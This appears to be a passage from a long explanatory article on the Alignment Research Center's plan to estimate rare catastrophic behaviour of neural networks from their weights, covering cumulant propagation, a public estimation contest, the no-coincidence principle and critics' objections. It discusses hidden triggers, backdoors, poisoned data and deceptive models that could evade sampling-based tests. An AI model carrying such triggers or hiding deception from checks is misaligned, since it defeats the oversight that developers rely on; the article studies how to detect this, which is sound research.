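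In theory, the principle is stricter than this, because the same explanation must work at every budget. With 10¹² runs, G must return something very close to 10⁻⁹. Even if a thousand of those runs were catastrophic, G could not infer from them that other inputs are similar, because that would be sampling. Either π must describe what causes the catastrophes, or G must derive it from the weights. An explanation that met the standard at every budget could therefore hardly omit an important trigger that G couldn't find by itself. But nobody can test this at a practical budget, and at small budgets G can return zero and still meet the standard, even if π describes the trigger in full.

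Random contexts don't remove the problem. Suppose the trigger lies entirely in the context and one context in a billion contains it. The output is then the same for every x in a given context, so the variance on the right-hand side is zero and the standard allows no error. "Zero" therefore fails the standard, but a tester who tried a million random contexts would have only about a 0.1% chance of meeting the trigger and would otherwise record a perfect score. The principle also doesn't cover contexts that an adversary chooses deliberately.

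ARC replies that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network should do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. It aims only to match sampling because some networks leave little room for improvement. In the example of the ten relevant bits, a budget of 512 runs lets G check half of the 1,024 combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. With three independent conditions, by contrast, knowing the structure reduced the work from about 10¹⁸ runs to three million. ARC expects its methods to do much better in practice than it can prove for the worst case.

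The reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about methods that mostly don't exist yet. It also leaves open whether the extra accuracy would extend to a rare trigger. An estimator could be far more accurate than sampling on a model's ordinary behaviour and still give a catastrophe zero probability.

### Networks with random weights

ARC began with problems that need no explanation. One was to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of k random planes. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. By the end of 2025, ARC had a mechanistic method for this problem that was competitive with sampling, and it has since developed fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products.

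In May 2026 it published a result for deeper networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

The method is called cumulant propagation. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many weakly related signals, so its total is close to a Gaussian. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how three activations vary together in ways that the pairs don't account for, and so on. For a true Gaussian, everything from the third order upwards is zero. The algorithm:

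1. picks a highest order K to keep track of;
2. starts from the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly;
3. calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before;
4. returns the estimated average at the output.

It never runs the network on an input. With K = 2 it amounts to the covariance propagation described earlier, and a higher K corrects for some of what a Gaussian leaves out.

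For a network of width n and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activation functions, the basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. They also proved that a more efficient version is about n times faster than sampling when the required squared error is about 1/n² or less.

An earlier form of the algorithm, without two later adjustments, would have failed because its error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance between two different neurons becomes small in a wide network, so a rough approximation causes little error, but a neuron's own variance stays large and the same approximation gets it badly wrong. The improved version calculates variances and similar terms separately. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers discovered these details only because they had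 set out to beat sampling. This is the best practical support so far for using sampling as a diagnostic, although it exposed a flaw in the estimator rather than a gap in an explanation.

In experiments with networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Their approximation errors build up from layer to layer, which does not happen with sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight when K is 3. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the unoptimised code is often slower than sampling.

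The researchers also tested rare events, which bear on the problem with "zero". They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. The estimator used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700.

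At probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million, the matching standard would allow an error ten times the true probability. The estimator's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It was more accurate than every other method tested, including always estimating zero, until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the reach of sampling. For rarer events, no method did much better than estimating zero.

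So a method designed to match sampling on ordinary averages can greatly exceed the standard on rare events, as ARC hoped. But the rare event in this test was an unusually large value of a quantity that follows a nearly Gaussian curve, and the first few cumulants describe that curve well enough to estimate how quickly it falls away. A trigger is a separate mechanism, which a random network doesn't have, and it may leave no visible trace in the averages, variances and third-order cumulants of ordinary activations.

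### The estimation challenge

Depth was the obvious weakness of these methods, so ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on them. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd scores programs by their squared error, which it reduces for programs that use less than the full budget. Any method is allowed, but when ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic and use no sampling.

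In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers and a budget equivalent to roughly 65,000 runs. One of these sampling methods, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's random-sampling reference. This method chooses its inputs more carefully than random sampling does, but it still relies on the assumption that they represent the rest.

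*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), describes how far behind the mechanistic approach was. One team changed how cumulant propagation handles fourth-order cumulants and cut last-layer error by 77% compared with the standard third-order version. Its error was still about eight times that of the spaced-input method on the same networks, and its contest score was about two and a half times worse than the random-sampling reference.

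Another entrant calculated that an estimator given the true averages and covariances in every layer would have come about fifth. Averages and covariances therefore contain most of the information needed for a competitive estimate, and the difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers.

The principle is that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists, not that anyone has found it, so these results don't refute it. But they are evidence against the expectation that such estimators would quickly win, and a missing explanation can't account for the results in this setting. For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. ARC also offered separate prizes for the most useful ideas. It was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in methods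 that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

### Networks that have learned something

ARC compares its work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an estimator that works at the start of training might keep working if an algorithm could update it after each training step. That update would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Low-order cumulants matter most in a random network, but training can make a few particular high-order ones important. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the explanation would have to specify which ones to keep.

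Wu and colleagues tried a small case without any such explanation. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the difference between the two instead of measuring it on sample inputs. The student learned, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason they give is that the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

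The first case where π is needed is a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose first layer of weights stays random while only the second is trained. In the principle's notation, the random first layer is the context c and the trained second layer is θ. Ordinary cumulant propagation should fail here, because in the worst case the trained weights could make high-order cumulants the largest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to approximate the sum that reaches this network's output neuron by a polynomial in the inputs, and to store the polynomial's coefficients in π. The coefficients fit within the size limit as long as the budget is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside training. G must then calculate the polynomial's cumulants by summing an infinite series. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is far larger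 than the input. For more moderate sizes, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025, and warned that the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice. A complete solution would still cover only one trained layer.

ARC approaches the problem with AlgZoo, a collection of tiny but fully trained networks. The ones it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

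| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network supports ARC's reply about structure. A handful of calculations gave its accuracy to within one part in 13,000, a precision that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to reach. The researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checked each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so they also had to use approximate symmetries for the 32-weight network, and the approach is infeasible for the 432-weight one.

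They have still learned a good deal about the largest of the three. One of its 16 hidden neurons approximately stores the largest number seen up to the step before last. Four others compare the latest number with the largest in the sequence so far, sometimes leaving out one particular position. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained one. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has worked out. The description of the first five is also only approximate, and the researchers haven't accounted for its errors.

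The test is designed to expose this kind of partial understanding. People can say what several parts of the network do, but they can't calculate from this how often the network is right. Running the network ten thousand times would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match that kind of precision mechanistically, and would consider success a major breakthrough. It suggests averaging the error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise in its weights to change its accuracy significantly, so that nobody can pass with one lucky guess.

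A language model can easily do the same task, so a method that can't explain a model with 432 weights has little chance of explaining one with billions. Winer writes that good solutions for simple cases with learned structure would be a huge win for ARC's plan, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

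## Whether explanations as strong as the model can be found

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to a second claim, that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. Developers need the second claim to be true as much as the first, because they can't check a model with an explanation that nobody can find.

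### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians believe many things that they can't prove. For example, nearly everyone believed that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π when Timothy Gowers wrote about this, though nobody had proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11%, there would have to be a reason, and nobody had seen any sign of one. Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which says that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though perhaps not a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), traces ARC's belief in explanations for neural networks to this principle.

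Prime numbers provide a real example. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As we count upwards, the primes that leave 3 are usually ahead, though one might expect an even split. Below 100, 13 primes leave 3 and 11 leave 1. Roughly speaking, the split is even only if we also count powers of primes. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave 3 to balance the squares. Mathematicians find this reason convincing, although the known proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

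Some coincidences are just luck. Hilton suggests weighing how surprising a coincidence is against the number of bits needed to state it. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and the principle doesn't imply that those ten have a reason.

By this measure, a hidden trigger that makes a language model write instructions for building a weapon is too unlikely to be a coincidence. A three-token trigger phrase takes about 48 bits to specify, so there are about 2⁴⁸ possible phrases, and it wouldn't be surprising if one of them produced an output with a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of occurring by accident. A page of working instructions is far less likely than that. If the principle holds for neural networks, something in the weights explains those instructions, even if the trigger never appears in a test.

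ARC has turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits without ever sending two different strings to the same result. Take a circuit that works on strings of 3n bits, and consider the 2²ⁿ strings that end in n zeros. A random rearrangement would send each of them to another string ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect this to happen about 2ⁿ times. The chance that it never happens is about

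e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, we would expect about a thousand cases, and the chance of there being none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a fast algorithm V can check explanations of this property. Every circuit with the property should have an explanation π, of reasonable length, that makes V accept, while 99% of random circuits should have no such π. If the 99% were 100%, V would be a proof checker, and facts of the form "no input does this" would always have short proofs. Most computer scientists think they don't. The weaker requirement lets V make occasional mistakes, as a heuristic explanation can.

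ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but dropped it partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore π. In the reversible version, inputs that break the property can be too rare to find by sampling, so V has to use the circuit's structure. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

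Even if the conjecture is true, it gives ARC only part of what it needs. "Reasonable length" means polynomial in the size of the circuit, which would allow an explanation as long as the square of that size, or 10²⁴ numbers for a model with a trillion weights. ARC thinks a length almost proportional to the circuit is probably enough, but the conjecture doesn't require it. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find π. If it is false for a deep reason, ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

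Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts the general principle. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected such a grid to exist for every size divisible by four, but ARC looked for a simple reason and couldn't find one. Matolcsi thought in 2025 that ARC was committed to believing either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason. He called this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on. A single exception in pure mathematics would damage ARC's plan less than it would damage the general principle, though, because the plan only needs explanations for networks that training can produce.

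### Learning the explanation alongside the model

Christiano's argument that explanations can be found began with the hope that an explanation has no more parameters than the model it explains. In its 2022 post on explaining model behaviours, the Alignment Research Center supposes that an explanation of why GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, links the words "happy" and "smile" fits into 175 billion numbers. If developers found models by trying weights at random, they could find the explanation the same way in no more time.

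Real training changes a model in small steps, so the argument has to hold at every step. Given a good explanation of the model at step N, updating it for step N + 1 should take a change no larger than the change to the model. The search for explanations would then always keep up with training. Christiano thought that if this worked for a search that tries small random changes, it would probably also work for gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

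An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. Christiano's counterexample is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change at every step according to simple rules. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but they can produce very complicated patterns.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example with made-up figures. Scientists observe the grid only through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

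The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so covers the distance in 100 steps. Now suppose that the scientists train a model which predicts the sensors by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and simulating it for 1,000 steps. ARC compares two ways to estimate how often B follows A in this model:

- Treat all cells as independent. The estimated share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and nothing connects A with B.
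- Add the glider. Its five cells appear by chance at about 0.004% of positions, and usually nothing gets in the way, so B should follow A on about 0.004% of steps.

The second estimate is forty times the product of the sensors' firing rates, which would be the estimate if the sensors fired independently. It is still less than half the observed rate, partly because it ignores gliders that form later.

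A glider is a small pattern, but another correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which could take more bits to describe than the rules of the game. A search that had learned the rules bit by bit would not necessarily have found that pattern too. Christiano argues that a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often enough when the model runs. Gliders appear at 0.004% of positions, so a search should find one after checking about 25,000 positions, or a grid about 160 cells wide. Simulating a larger grid for 1,000 steps takes much more computation than that. If a pattern is so rare that it appears only in an astronomically large grid, then running the model also takes an astronomical amount of computation, and a search given the same amount has enough to look for the pattern.

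Christiano therefore proposed that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding the model and running it. In 2022 he called this plausible.

The glider argument doesn't help much with hidden triggers. Gliders are easy to find because they turn up by themselves, but waiting for a trigger that appears in one input in a trillion to turn up would take about a trillion runs, which is no better than sampling. For such triggers, ARC has to rely on the search picking up structure as training creates it. That may be enough if training builds the whole mechanism. But a model might combine planning and knowledge it learned for ordinary tasks into harmful behaviour on an input it has never received. The explanation would then contain all the parts, but the estimator would still have to work out how they combine.

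An explanation can also be very short and still be useless. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without data from human games. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle describe it completely. But one would have to repeat the training to learn anything about AlphaZero from this program. Mike Winer of ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these ideas half-baked, and ARC doesn't yet have a good way to encode every kind of structure.

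In 2026 Christiano also appealed to the history of mathematics. People have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, so perhaps it can also find explanations for them. This gives some reason for optimism, but mathematicians never had to explain a discovery with about the same effort as it took to make it. If explaining a large model took a thousand times as much compute as training it, the historical pattern would continue and ARC's plan would still fail.

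In 2022, Christiano raised the worry that ARC may have just moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". He answered that once people have a formal definition of an explanation and an algorithm that can check one, finding explanations becomes a well-defined search problem, though it may be intractable. He also argued that ARC asks for less than most interpretability researchers do, since people needn't understand the explanations. If even this is infeasible, interpretability as a whole probably has a problem.

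### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's greatest fear about the plan concerns what ARC calls empirical regularities, facts that a model has picked up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the economic conditions of the time, none of which is in the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept as given that "Obama" follows "Barack".

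If an explanation can accept some facts as given, someone has to decide which ones. "The model behaves nicely when asked" is also a pattern in the data, and an explanation that accepts it without explaining it can't reveal deception. Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers often put off their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities. He came to suspect that the project would fail at this point.

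At the time, ARC planned to rely on capacity allocation instead of drawing a line between what to explain and what to leave unexplained. The search for explanations would have a budget, set as a percentage of the compute used to train the model, and a score for how important each thing was to explain. It would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain. ARC hoped the search would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

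In Matolcsi's example, a model has learned only that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but the search for an explanation rediscovers gravity. A search that explains things the model hasn't learned could use up its budget too soon. It can take arbitrarily more compute than training did, because the world contains far more reasons than the model has learned.

Explaining only the model's own thinking would require separating it from the model's picture of the world, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can do this. Developers sometimes need the picture of the world too, for instance to estimate how likely a model is to encounter a signal to start a coup. A model's thinking may also be full of things it can't explain about itself, as human psychology is, so a search for explanations could waste effort there too.

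The remaining rule is that an explanation should cover what the model knows. Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. For example, he thought it made no sense to ask what one of ARC's tiny AlgZoo networks understands. Success with those networks would therefore not show how to apply the rule to a large model.

The search for an explanation also has to start before anyone knows which behaviour will matter. Developers spend most of their training compute on teaching a model to predict text, before they train it to guard a vault or do any other particular job, and the search has to run alongside this stage too. ARC proposes explaining why the model predicts text well, then adapting the explanation during later training. A model's general abilities can be adapted to a specific job with fairly little extra training, so perhaps an explanation of those abilities can be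 too. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory but finds it daunting.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered avoiding real data. One neural network could turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and another could judge whether an output was catastrophic. The probability of catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical quantity. But the network that produces the inputs would itself be trained on real data, so the same problem would remain. One ARC researcher had hoped to leave empirical regularities for later but decided that Matolcsi was basically right, and that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC takes the objections seriously enough to recommend Matolcsi's posts to readers.

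### The 2026 reply

The most detailed answer appeared under the same post in 2026. Its author mentions being back at ARC and is evidently Christiano, who is ARC's executive director again. Matolcsi, the best-informed critic, thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly, so he has not yet assessed the reply.

Christiano concedes that the old plan had the weakness Matolcsi described. In 2025 ARC expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If ARC could accept that without explanation, it was hard to say why it could not accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

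ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely computational. For example, the rules of chess, a chess-playing network and a particular opponent together form a well-defined mathematical system, so an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely the network is to win after losing its queen. ARC would take only facts about data from an unknown source as given, so it couldn't excuse a failure to explain the network by calling the network's behaviour an empirical regularity.

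ARC has also changed what it expects of a single explanation. It used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), with π chosen to explain the quantity X. It now imagines a family of estimators,

G_m(X | π),

where m is the amount of computation available. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for one π with roughly a trillion parameters that serves for typical questions about the network, while G works out finer detail as m grows. So nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the model are important, which was the purpose of capacity allocation.

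Unusually specific questions are an exception, because G may need up to about n extra bits of advice to answer a question that takes n bits to state. For a question about one three-token phrase, that is about 48 bits, which is negligible compared with a trillion parameters. But a catastrophe detector could be a network with ten billion 16-bit weights, and G might then need 160 billion extra bits. Christiano similarly says that predicting a chess game between two networks requires an explanation of each. Developers might therefore have to explain the detector along with the model, which should be feasible if explaining a network takes about as much compute as training it.

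The extra advice doesn't help with questions that nobody thinks to ask. Developers who don't know a trigger phrase can't ask about it, and there are more than 100 trillion three-token phrases, too many to ask about one by one. They have to ask how often the detector responds overall, and rely on π to contain whatever makes it respond.

| Matolcsi's objection | What ARC now proposes | What remains difficult |
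|---|---|---|
| Some facts have no explanation inside the model | Take only facts about real data as given | Learning those facts reliably |
| The search may waste effort on truths the model doesn't know | Follow the structure that training builds | Choosing which facts about the data to learn |
| Limited effort may miss the parts that hide deception | Explain all the learned structure | Making a complete explanation affordable |

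The change matters most for the last objection, because developers with a complete explanation don't need a score that can detect deception. But this works only if the explanation is complete. If the search runs out of compute halfway, developers again have to ask what the explanation left out and whether that was dangerous. Christiano admits that the new plan looks much more ambitious and that it shifts the difficulty to the earlier steps. ARC can't yet produce such an explanation even for its 432-weight network.

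The gravity problem is smaller than before but remains. ARC plans to learn facts about the environment much as a model does, by adjusting them until they give good predictions, but it would predict quantities inside the computation rather than the raw data. Christiano argues that if ARC learned everything about the environment needed to predict the model's loss, it would capture at least everything the model could have learned. If the model did well without Newton's theory, ARC's method should be able to as well.

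This is a better rule than "explain what the AI knows", because it doesn't depend on deciding what a network understands. It also covers outside tools, since the explanation can include the learned fact that a calculator gives correct answers without explaining how the calculator works. But the learner might learn different facts than the model did, even from the same data, and the explanation would have a gap wherever the model uses a fact the learner lacks. Christiano acknowledges that choosing which facts to learn is still a question of how to allocate capacity, and that ARC has given this area less attention than the rest.

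Learning from data can still do better than plain sampling. Winer gives the example of inputs that follow a bell curve of known width (standard deviation) but unknown average. ARC would use the samples to estimate the average and then calculate the model's behaviour over the whole curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails when its input is above 3, which happens about once in 740 inputs. With 1,000 samples, counting failures typically gives an error of about 86% of the true rate. Estimating the average first and then calculating the rate gives an error of about 10%.

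The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If a small separate group of inputs near 10 never appeared among the samples, both methods would miss it. Christiano accepts that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses, and that it matters how well those hold up in new conditions. So the risk of assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones remains for the world, but not for the model. Winer accepts this risk except for poisoned data, which someone has altered on purpose. Training text written by another, unexplained AI would raise a similar doubt.

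### Unreadable code and finished models

An explanation can exist and still be practically impossible to find in the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before, but nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. Such a program still has an explanation, such as the original code and a record of the rewriting, but someone who has only the rewritten version has no practical way to recover it. The same could be done to a neural network, and Winer writes that analysing its weights would then be hopeless in the worst case.

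ARC therefore wants to follow training from the start. Whenever the model learns something, the search would add it to the explanation. Winer's examples include the fact that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, and a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. If a harmful plan relied on a fact that the model had learned but people didn't know, the estimator would have that fact too. Arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting all such facts from a finished model is infeasible, but Winer thinks extracting them during training probably isn't.

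Winer agrees that this loosely amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. Developers would still need the ordinary network, because its design was chosen for performance alone. For economic reasons, they would probably use the explanation to align the network and then deploy the network.

This is a problem for models that already exist. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and a company replied that it no longer trained models from scratch, and only further trained a base model from 2024. He believed ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. A company that had kept its data, code and random seed might be able to repeat the original training exactly and follow it the second time, but that would cost about as much as training the model again. People who have only a model's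 published weights couldn't repeat the training.

The obstacle is a worst case, and ordinary training may leave weights that are far easier to read than deliberately scrambled ones. Researchers have found real structure in trained networks, including ARC's own small ones. But a method that works only on readable weights might miss a trigger hidden in unreadable ones, so developers who used it on an existing model would have weaker grounds for trusting a check that finds nothing wrong.

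### The odds

Christiano and Matolcsi have both put numbers on ARC's chances, but the numbers refer to different things.

| Whose estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | Very likely | Good explanations exist for computational phenomena, including the behaviour of neural networks |
| Christiano, 2026 | Less than 50% | Explaining such a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it |
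| Christiano, 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete |
| ARC researchers, as Matolcsi recalled in 2025 | Usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| Matolcsi, 2025 | About 0% | ARC's ambitious agenda works |

The 10% is the probability of achieving every part of what Christiano considers the most ambitious goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. The methods would have to work for models trained on real-world data, separating what is learned about the environment from what is computed. The estimates would also have to be as good as ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling can't answer. All of this has to happen by a deadline, so the probability could be low even if the method would work given more time.

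He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Matolcsi's figure is for a principled, scalable solution to a significant part of the alignment problem. He admits that it might sound overconfident. But he writes that the stakes are so high that he would have stayed at ARC if he had raised the number only out of fear of overconfidence, so he relied on his own view of the arguments. He sees a decent chance that ARC will develop a useful technique along the way, as interpretability research did with sparse autoencoders. He made his estimate before the 2026 reply.

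Matolcsi and Christiano come closer to agreeing on what would count as progress. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed and surprised if ARC developed one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then have some hope for more realistic models. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
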